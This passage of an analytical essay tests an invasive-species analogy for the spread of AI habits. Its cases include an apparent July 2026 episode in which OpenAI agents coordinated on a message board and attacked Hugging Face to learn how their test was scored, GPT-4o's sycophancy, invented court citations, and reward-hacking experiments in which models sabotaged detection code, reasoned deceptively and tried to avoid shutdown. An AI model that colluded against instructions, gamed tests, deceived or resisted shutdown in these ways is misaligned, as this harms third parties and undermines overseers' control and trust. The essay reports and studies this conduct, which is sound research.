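Later copies may also do better than earlier ones. When a small model passed notes from one generation to the next, its success at setting up a copy rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Crawley and Tanaka hold each unit's ability fixed, so they leave out this kind of improvement.

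### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the largest known case of unplanned collaboration between AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in all.

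OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a shared message board. Three hours later 53 agents were posting on it, and about 1,200 eventually did. On 11 July about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored to help them cheat.

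This was recruitment within an existing population, not reproduction. OpenAI launched the agents itself, and many of those that joined the board later came from further batches it started on 10 and 11 July. Crawley and Tanaka count recruits as additions, so by their definition the population on the board grew. But recruitment can continue only as long as there are more agents to recruit.

Within that limit, recruitment was effective. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly took part. If agents join this readily, a large group could form much faster by recruitment than by copying, and a developer that starts thousands of agents at once may already have more than the critical number.

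The attack is also some evidence that larger groups can do more. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and warns that those agents made mistakes.

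The 1,200 agents on the board cannot be meaningfully compared with the critical size of 463, because that figure describes an invented population and these agents were not trying to add more agents. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". That seems fair as a warning about how readily agents collaborate against their instructions, but the incident is not evidence that they can sustain a growing population.

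OpenAI had already disrupted this behaviour once. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and on 6 July the company replaced the affected system, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had built new boards. Erasing the messages removed what the earlier agents had shared, but the new agents still tended to look for other agents and work with them.

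The attack ended in two stages. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

The main loss therefore came all at once and, as far as anyone has established, was not a response to the attack. It is little help in estimating the steady rate at which defenders could remove agents, which the model needs. OpenAI also ran these agents on computers where it could end their runs. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR had found a few months earlier that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very robust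 against an active effort to shut them down.

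## Have AI habits outrun institutions built for people?

Five well-documented cases suggest that AI habits have not outrun institutions built for people in the way enemy release would predict. Some institutions have received more AI-generated text than people can check, and one popular chatbot became much more flattering after a change in training weakened the signal that had restrained it. But an AI system's learned habit did not keep multiplying by itself in any of these cases. The clearest runaway process among them, a stock market crash in 2010, came from simple trading programs that did not learn.

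Floods and compounding habits can both overload a check, but they grow differently. In a flood, something becomes easy to produce, so people produce more of it. The flow levels off at whatever people choose to send and drops if they lose interest. A habit compounds when its results create more occasions for the same habit, as in the office example, where each approval led to more than one new request. That growth continues until something limits it.

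Five questions help to distinguish these cases: what the habit was, what had kept it in check before, whether it compounded, how soon a countermeasure came, and how much of the work the model did compared with the people using it.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

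During training, an OpenAI model writes several answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

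As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.5 points ahead. If the ratings make up 20% of the total score, the candid answer scores 0.06 points higher overall (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5). If their share rises to 40% and both signals score the answers as before, the flattering answer scores 0.08 points higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The two answers score equally when the ratings make up about 29% of the total.

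This is the closest of the five cases to a lost check, because OpenAI could identify the check and what weakened it. But enemy release involves an unchanged species in a new place. Here OpenAI weakened the check during training, and the model it released had a stronger habit than its predecessor.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update's skills and behaviour had generally given good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had also run A/B tests, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked the update, as people tend to like flattery. The A/B tests therefore had the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both relied heavily on user approval.

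The only warning came from some of the experts who tried the model by hand and thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week because OpenAI ran the model on computers it controlled and had kept the old version, whereas nobody can withdraw an invasive thistle in this way.

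OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that the flattery grew during those days. It could have grown more slowly, because flattering answers get approving ratings, which can shape the next round of training. The withdrawal stopped that cycle, at least for this update. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good.

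The milder tendency is harder to remove, partly because the people in the best position to complain about it may enjoy it. In this respect they differ from the predators that keep rabbits in check, which don't grow fond of their prey. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored access for paying customers. Users had various reasons for objecting, and they wanted the version restored after the April update, not the update itself.

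Newer models may even have become more agreeable. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by Nature, of 50 traits that researchers found in language models between late 2022 and late 2025. The analysts reran the original prompts on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared, but the newer models approved of users' preferences more often. The analysis had not been peer reviewed, and approving of preferences is only one part of sycophancy.

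### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, or produce false statements that sound right, such as a reference to a court case that never happened. Such an error can have serious consequences in court, but Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that training and testing encourage hallucination. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Guessing scores worse than leaving a blank only if the test deducts more than about 0.11 points for a wrong answer.

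Lawyers have always misread cases, but they rarely cited cases that did not exist, because they usually found their cases by looking them up. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to write the brief can skip that research without noticing that they have also lost the check that each case exists.

The best-known early example is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

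Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains this database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 on 23 November 2026. A separate tracker for Britain reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

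The running total can only grow, so it doesn't show that Charlotin has been logging fewer new cases. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 in the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter.

This decline will probably shrink somewhat as he finds older decisions. Between 10 October and 23 November the database grew by 150 cases, but it held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. The third quarter would need another 86 cases to match the first, which is possible but would be a large correction. A forecast in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) assumed that the pace of early 2026 would continue, and now looks too high.

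People still use AI to write court documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study that found signs of AI drafting in over a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. The share is uncertain because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. But if use is rising while known cases fall, an AI-assisted filing is now less likely to end up in Charlotin's database.

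Charlotin gives most of the credit to better models and tools. The analysis of 50 traits supports him, since it found that the newest models almost never cite academic sources that do not exist. On average, the traits that faded did so about 16 months after researchers first described them. If he is right, AI developers did more than the courts to reduce the problem, by changing the habit itself.

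The courts responded too, mostly by enforcing American lawyers' existing responsibility for what they sign. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 entries involving American lawyers in October 2026. Of these, 158 had a recorded payment of more than a dollar, counting both fines and other parties' legal fees. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, but said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they first corrected their filing.

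One of the harshest outcomes came in a trademark dispute in New York. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with false citations, one in reply to the judge's demand for an explanation. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

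New rules have come more slowly and differ from court to court. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 change to one set of American court rules, under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Vaquill reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but rejected a certification rule for AI. Output from specialised software also needs checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before they answer.

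Invented citations could multiply if they appeared in court rulings, because later lawyers and judges rely on earlier rulings. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a ruling by a federal court in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision and statements by fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to help draft the ruling. In October 2026 the appeals court moved the case to another judge. An Oklahoma judge has acknowledged that one of his rulings cited two cases that ChatGPT invented. These incidents are worrying because judges are supposed to catch fake citations, but there is no sign that lawyers are copying many fake cases from rulings.

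The rapid rise in 2025 therefore looks more like propagule pressure than like one population multiplying. Thousands of people separately filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Vaquill found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves, who often cannot afford a lawyer to check what the chatbot wrote.

Scientific journals have had less success so far. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports that one in 277 papers in PubMed, a medical and life sciences database, contained invented references in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Another study, which also covered engineering and computer science, found a rise from one in 1,600 papers to one in 435.

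One likely reason for the difference is that a lawyer can gain from exposing an opponent's fake case, while a peer reviewer gains nothing by looking up 60 references. Another is that papers often take many months to appear, so those published in early 2026 partly reflect the models of 2025, and some authors still use old models. If the share of papers with fake references were still rising in 2027, that would be stronger evidence that journals lack a check that courts have.

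### Bug reports and job applications

Some institutions never had to check whether people had made an effort, because taking part required effort. This changed for curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid a reward, or *bounty*, to anyone who found a security flaw in curl.

A chatbot asked to find a security flaw will often describe one in convincing technical detail, whether or not it exists. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, was already complaining about such reports in January 2024. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were worthless AI text. The share of reports that identified a real vulnerability fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025.

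Stenberg wrote that a report typically took three or four people half an hour to three hours each. If three people spend an hour on every report, finding one real flaw takes the team 20 hours of work when 15% of reports are right and 60 hours when 5% are. The people who send bad reports do almost none of this work, and a small chance of a reward makes sending one worthwhile.

The project first tried to ban people who sent worthless reports, then ended the bounty in January 2026, two years after Stenberg's first complaint. This also ended rewards for useful reports, and the programme had paid over $100,000 for 87 real vulnerabilities. AI could also help skilled people find bugs. In 2025 a security researcher used AI tools to find dozens of genuine ones in curl.

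By April 2026, Stenberg was saying that worthless reports had largely given way to a great many reports, a lot of them very good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. It is hard to say whether removing the bounty or better AI tools did more to raise the quality. Either way, the reports remained a burden after most of the worthless ones stopped, because volunteers need time to read good reports too.

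False reports did not multiply on their own. A false report earned nothing, and it led to another only when the person who sent it tried again. People chose how many reports to send and had to submit each one.

Job applications raise a different problem, because the reader cannot simply check whether a cover letter is true. Economists call a signal *costly* when it is informative because only some people will make the effort to send it. Suppose half of all applicants are strong, and that 80% of strong applicants but only 30% of weak ones write a letter tailored to the job. A tailored letter then means a 73% chance that the applicant is strong (0.8 ÷ 1.1). If AI lets 95% of both groups send one, the chance drops to 50%, the same as if the employer had picked an applicant at random.

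Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert measured this effect in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short-term work. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job. Employers would pay considerably more for a worker with a tailored application before tools like ChatGPT were available, but not afterwards.

To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case on one platform. Employers elsewhere can rely more on interviews, tests or recommendations, although these take more of their time.

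Job applications can also increase through a loop, but this one is driven by applicants reacting to each other. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 500 interviews a month and send ten applications each, so they get one interview for every 20 applications. If some people use AI to apply for more jobs, the others receive fewer replies and do the same. Once everyone sends 40, they get one interview for every 80 applications. The average person still has half an interview a month, but employers have four times as much to read. A model can make every step easier, but the same thing would happen with any tool that wrote letters quickly, whatever it had learned.

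### The market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash shows how quickly simple behaviours can reinforce each other, but it isn't evidence about learned habits, because the programs involved followed rules that people had written.

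Markets were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours because the firm had traded partly by hand and used programs that also factored in price and time.

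Trading volume usually shows how many buyers there are, so selling in proportion to it is a sensible rule on most days. But high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades all counted as volume, so the selling program sold faster.

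The threshold for this loop is easy to work out if we ignore all other trading. Suppose traders resell each contract *m* times within a minute. Every contract the program sells then produces a volume of 1 + *m*, and a minute later the program sells

*k* = 0.09 × (1 + *m*)

more contracts in response. If traders resell each contract five times, *k* is 0.54 and the effect dies away. If they resell it 12 times, *k* is 1.17, and the program's rate of selling multiplies almost fivefold in ten minutes. The turning point is at about ten resales. The *k* in the office example worked in the same way, except that there a round took a week.

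Between 2:41 and 2:45 p.m. the price of the contracts fell by more than 5%. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for some minutes because traders' computers had stopped making serious offers for them. Some shares of well-known companies sold for a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades.

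The exact causes are still disputed. The exchange's operator objected that the firm made more than half of its sales after the market had started to rise again. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to related charges, but few experts think he could have caused the crash alone. Feedback between the programs explains why the market fell so fast better than it explains why the fall began.

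Within weeks, in June 2010, regulators began requiring a five-minute pause in trading of any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they replaced this rule with limits on how far a share price can move in a short time. They also lowered the threshold for stopping trading across the whole market from a 10% fall to a 7% fall.

These pauses respond to falling prices regardless of which program caused the fall, so they aren't tuned to any particular program. That makes them fast but crude. On 24 August 2015 they stopped trading more than 1,200 times, which made some funds harder to price.

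### Do learned shortcuts carry over to new settings?

Experiments can test whether a habit from training reappears where the model's designers never meant it to, which none of the five cases does. Many of these experiments concern *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by making a faulty program appear to pass its tests.

In August 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues published *School of Reward Hacks*, in which they trained models on about 1,000 examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as filling a poem with words the grader checked for. The models then cheated in new settings. One of them, GPT-4.1, also gave alarming answers to unrelated questions and tried to avoid being shut down.

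Training a model on examples of cheating is rather artificial. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic instead let a model learn to cheat by trial and error on programming tasks from the company's real training. They first gave it documents describing possible cheats, such as ending a program early with a code that means success, so that the tests seem to have passed.

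After the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it also behaved badly in ways it had not been trained to, on tasks that did not involve the same cheats. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning was deceptive about half the time.

Anthropic then gave the model standard safety training, which consisted of ordinary conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. The training had acted as a tuned countermeasure, leaving the misbehaviour largely intact outside the setting where it was applied. An office that judged this model by chatting to it would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

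Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting was a much odder remedy, but it worked better. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour in other tasks fell by 75% to 90%, probably because it no longer associated cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. Whether bad behaviour spreads to other tasks may therefore depend less on the shortcut than on what the model learns about when the shortcut is allowed.

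These results support the idea that a habit can persist outside the setting that shaped it, but they are an imperfect match for enemy release. An introduced thistle produces seed as it did at home, whereas Anthropic's model did things it had not done in training. The experiment also began with documents that taught the model how to cheat, and it did not measure whether the misbehaviour would grow in a real institution.

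In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents made extensive efforts to find out how a test was scored, so AI models also try to get round tests outside deliberate experiments. Those agents were still taking a test, though, so evidence from ordinary workplaces would be more relevant. But the best-known cases from everyday use resulted much more from what people did with the models.

### The cases side by side

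| Case | Habit | Earlier check | Did it compound? | Countermeasure | Main source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Flattering users | OpenAI's main reward signal | No sign of it, though users' ratings could have fed later training | OpenAI withdrew the update in under a week | The model's habit, strengthened by users' ratings |
| Invented court citations, 2023 onwards | Producing a plausible reference when none is known | Lawyers had to look up cases | Hardly; many people brought in the same habit separately | Fines within months; cases began to fall in 2026, probably because of better models | Both the model and the people who did not check |
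| Reports to curl, 2024–2026 | Describing a flaw whether or not it exists | Writing a credible report took skill and time | No | The project ended its bounty after two years; good reports still arrive in large numbers | Mostly people, helped by cheap text |
| Job applications, 2022 onwards | Writing a tailored letter on request | Writing one took effort | Only through applicants, who apply more as replies become rarer | None that restores the old signal | People, helped by cheap text |
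| Market crash, 2010 | Selling in proportion to recent volume | Human traders watched price and time | Yes, within minutes | A five-second pause at once; new rules from the following month | Interacting programs with fixed rules |

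## Where does the comparison fail?

The weakest part of the comparison between AI habits and invasive species is its premise that training restrains AI habits more than real institutions do, which nobody has shown. The comparison also fails because a thistle that loses fewer seeds leaves more descendants without anyone's help, whereas an AI model's habit reaches more places only if people copy the model or give it more to do. In some ways AI habits are harder to contain than thistles, because a new model can reach millions of users within days, and an AI agent may get round a new check much faster than rabbits became resistant to a virus.

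### Who decides what gets copied

Organisms reproduce with variation, and the variants that leave the most offspring become common. A model's habits spread differently, because a developer copies the whole model and decides what to build next. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction. If it escapes that control, it becomes *feral* and selection becomes *blind*, meaning nobody chooses which traits to favour.

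By this definition, today's AI models are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Domesticated models can still be dangerous, as dogs bred for fighting are. But Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect selfish traits to build up while developers select against them.

Hendrycks anticipates this objection in an appendix to his paper and argues that developers have less choice than they seem to, because a company that removes a selfish but profitable trait may lose out to one that keeps it. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. A habit can also pass to a later model without direct copying, because developers reuse training data, designs and training environments.

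Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can make technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it can cause harm in many ways, whereas reactors fail in a few well-understood ways.

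Both sides may be right about different habits. Competition discourages faults that customers notice and dislike, but it does little to discourage flattery, which many customers enjoy, or an agent's habit of gaining access it doesn't need, which they may never notice.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find the comparison with dogs too reassuring. In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they warn that AI development is moving from "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, towards "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions produce successors.

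Müller and his colleagues also argue that animal breeders changed traits like coat colour or the taste of milk, which made animals no harder to control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might make them harder to control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players and are as easy to control as ever. But a chess program can only choose moves, so we can learn little from it about controlling an agent with a browser and access to a company's files.

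Developers may also miss rare faults. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that developers judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a habit causes harm in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, but customers who run a million tasks a day will encounter it about 100 times daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also worked without understanding genetics. They did, but a breeder's mistake affects only one litter at first, while a developer's can reach every customer.

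This dispute matters less for enemy release than it may seem. Austin's rabbits overran Australia without first evolving there, so an AI habit wouldn't need to evolve either. It would need a substitute for breeding, though. Either its results would have to create more occasions for it, or people would have to respond by giving the agent more work. Runaway spread is therefore less likely for a habit than for a species, and when it occurs, people will often be part of the feedback loop.

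### Recall and released copies

A developer can replace every copy of a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. This is probably the best reason to expect AI habits to be easier to stop than invasive species.

But the same system that allows a quick recall can deliver a bad heuristic to all users at once. Ecologists can sometimes remove an invader while it still occupies a few fields, but a faulty update may have no such early stage, because hundreds of millions of people can start using it within days.

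Recall also depends on someone noticing the problem and being willing to act. Hendrycks expects recall to become harder as institutions come to rely on AI agents. He compares these agents to the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign to be more secure. Some people may also grow attached to an AI system and resist its removal.

Developers cannot recall open-weight models that other people have downloaded. Boudry quotes Müller and his colleagues as saying that many users, hobbyists and competitors then shape which versions spread, and that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for obedience, while later users may select for evasion of filters. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also shaped medieval crops and dogs, often without a plan and in many directions. He adds that if someone selects a model for harmful traits, the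 harm comes from that person's intentions, not from blind evolution.

This is a fair point about evolution, but it doesn't help the institution that has to deal with the model. Whether a partial recall is enough depends on how the habit compounds. In the office example, *k* was the number of extra requests that each approval led to, and approvals ran away if every request passed and *k* was above 1. Suppose *k* is 1.5 and a developer withdraws a share *f* of all copies. If each approval creates new requests at random among all the copies, and those meant for withdrawn copies come to nothing, *k* falls to

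1.5 × (1 − *f*)

This is below 1 if *f* is more than a third, so growth stops even if most copies are still running. But if each copy creates new requests only for itself, *k* is still 1.5 in every office that keeps its copy. Recalling 90% of the copies would then stop growth in 90% of the offices but not in the rest.

### Checks before release, and people who want the invader

Enemies usually catch up with an introduced species after it has spread, but people can test an AI system before they release it. They can also build limits into the places where it will work. Both precautions make runaway spread less likely.

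Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a check of this kind. They want developers to assess five properties of an AI system and its surroundings:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it has ways to change them
- whether anything, such as customer demand or a test score, favours some versions over others
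- what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud computers or an institution's procedures

Developers could release a system only if it met fixed conditions, for example that it must not obtain cloud computing by itself and that they must be able to revoke each version of an agent. The assessment covers systems that could evolve, but memory and access also matter for simple habits. An agent that forgets everything and loses its access after each task has few ways to build on earlier results.

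Foresight works best against problems that people have already seen. OpenAI released a sycophantic model and only then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. Boudry himself expects it to be very hard to predict which kinds of feral AI might cause trouble.

People may also want the invader. Settlers brought rabbits to Australia for hunting and prickly pear for hedges. An office that adopts an AI agent gets its work done faster, while much of the harm from the agent's habits may fall on people elsewhere. Managers may deliberately weaken a check because it delays something they value, as they did in the office example by making approval automatic. So foresight makes runaway spread less likely only where the people who can impose a check also suffer if it fails.

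### How fast each side adapts

Rabbits took several outbreaks to become much more resistant to myxomatosis, but AI systems could adapt much faster. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the time they take, and that several generations of AI could pass within minutes. An agent may not even need a new generation if it can try several ways round an obstacle during a single task.

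If an AI system takes *a* days on average to find a way round a check, and the institution then takes *b* days to repair it, the institution has no working check for *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. If the system needs 300 days and the repair takes 30, that share is 9%. If the system needs only three days, the share rises to 91%. To get back to 9%, the institution would have to finish each repair in about seven hours.

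Boudry quotes a warning by Müller and his colleagues that imperfect containment of an evolving AI would favour the versions that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this for AI that has gone feral, but expects an arms race rather than a permanent defeat. Defenders have been in such a race with computer viruses for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey.

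The history of computer viruses is somewhat reassuring, but people defending against them could often install a fix within days, while courts and journals may take months to agree on one. The rule that predators and parasites rarely wipe out the species they feed on is less reassuring here, because it fails most often with introduced species. The brown tree snake and the rosy wolfsnail both wiped out native species that had not evolved alongside them.

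Speed matters much less for a fixed habit. A model that always requests access in the same way won't get around a new rule unless it can search for alternatives, keep notes between tasks or go through more training. But developers could accidentally train it to adapt. If they train the next version on records of successful office tasks, and most of the successful agents got past the reviewer, it may learn to do the same.

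### A native range that may not exist

A species can escape its enemies only if those enemies limited its numbers before it moved. Training is the obvious equivalent of the native range for an AI habit, but it may restrain the habit less than a real institution would, because the institution has colleagues, customers, auditors and laws that the training environment lacked. Deployment would then add enemies, and under the enemy release theory the habit should become rarer.

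Invented court citations partly fit this reversed pattern. If Kalai and his colleagues are right that training rewards guessing, the habit moved from a setting that encouraged it to courts that punished it.

Courts lost a check when lawyers stopped looking up their own cases, but that check had restrained lawyers and was never part of the model's training. The same is true of the effort that once limited job applications and bug reports. So people who say that AI has escaped its checks may be conflating what restrained the model during training with what restrained the people who used to do the work.

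Guam's birds and American chestnuts, which had no defence against a new threat, may be a better comparison for these institutions. An employer who never needed protection from unlimited cover letters won't have any when they arrive. The newcomer then succeeds because its surroundings are defenceless, whether or not it has escaped anything. Such institutions need new defences, and putting the old training checks back would do little to help them.

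Someone who favours the comparison could answer that training does restrain some habits. The reset after each task in the office example is one such restraint, and OpenAI found that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. That is a good reason to examine each habit separately. Until researchers have done so for many habits, nobody can tell whether deployment usually removes restraints or adds them, so this difference could make runaway spread more or less likely.

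### What would anyone count?

A habit has no obvious births or deaths to count. Researchers could instead count the offices that use an agent, the requests it makes, or the requests that succeed, but one of these measures can rise while another falls.

| What someone counts | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Offices that use the agent | 100 | 200 |
| Requests per office each week | 50 | 20 |
| All requests each week | 5,000 | 4,000 |
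| Share approved | 10% | 40% |
| Approved requests each week | 500 | 1,600 |

The number of offices has doubled, requests have fallen by a fifth, and approvals have more than tripled. An observer could report growth or decline, depending on which figure they used.

One solution is to count the carriers of a habit. *The natural selection of bad science* describes a model of this kind for research laboratories. In each round, one laboratory dies, and another with a high accumulated pay-off produces a successor that imperfectly inherits its methods. A poor research habit can then spread through the births and deaths of its carriers, though it has none of its own. Counting carriers would work for AI if offices copied each other's agents, but it would miss a habit that grows inside a single office.

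For that case, it makes more sense to count events and trace which ones led to others, as *k* does. *Spread of the cycles* refers to a long-established result in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, that a single system can acquire features that help it persist through repeated trials, without any population of systems. A habit could therefore become entrenched in one institution, though population growth formulas may not apply. This difference makes runaway spread harder to define and measure, but doesn't change how likely it is.

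### Does the comparison need agents?

Some critics object that AI systems are too unlike living things for any such comparison. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that algorithms, including those called AI agents, are not agents. An organism continually builds and repairs itself, which gives it its own goal of staying alive. This requires no thoughts or intentions, so a bacterium that swims towards food is an agent in Jaeger's sense. An algorithm gets its objectives, data and surroundings from people, so it always acts on behalf of somebody else.

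Jaeger adds that an organism's "software" and "hardware" are inseparable, and that organisms have to cope with a world full of badly defined problems. He says algorithms operate in a small world where everything is already well defined. This last claim is harder to defend now that AI agents use browsers and look for their own ways around obstacles, though Jaeger could still reply that they only imitate what an organism does.

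If he is right about goals, scenarios in which AI systems plan to take power for their own sake become less plausible. The argument from enemy release doesn't depend on AI systems having goals. The selling program in the 2010 crash had no goals of its own, but the effects of its selling still led its simple rule to sell more. Myxoma virus cannot reproduce without a rabbit's cells, yet it spread across Australia. Boudry, who also doubts that today's AI systems have drives, similarly concedes that a virus can do great harm without wanting to kill anyone.

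The source of a goal also matters less than its effects. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored. Jaeger could fairly say that people had given them the test and rewarded good scores, but Hugging Face still had to lock the agents out.

His argument does identify one difference that makes runaway spread less likely. A rabbit looks for food whether or not anyone wants it to, while a model does nothing until somebody runs it. If an office stops assigning tasks to its agent, the agent's habits stop too. This protection weakens when companies leave agents running for weeks with broad instructions, since someone then has to decide to stop them.

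### What an analogy can prove

In an argument by analogy, we infer that two things that share some features probably share another. The inference is only as strong as the link between the shared features and the inferred one in the case we know better. For enemy release, that link is uncertain. Introduced species usually lose enemies, but the evidence that this makes their populations grow is weak. Applying the idea to AI adds the doubts about copying, counting and the native range.

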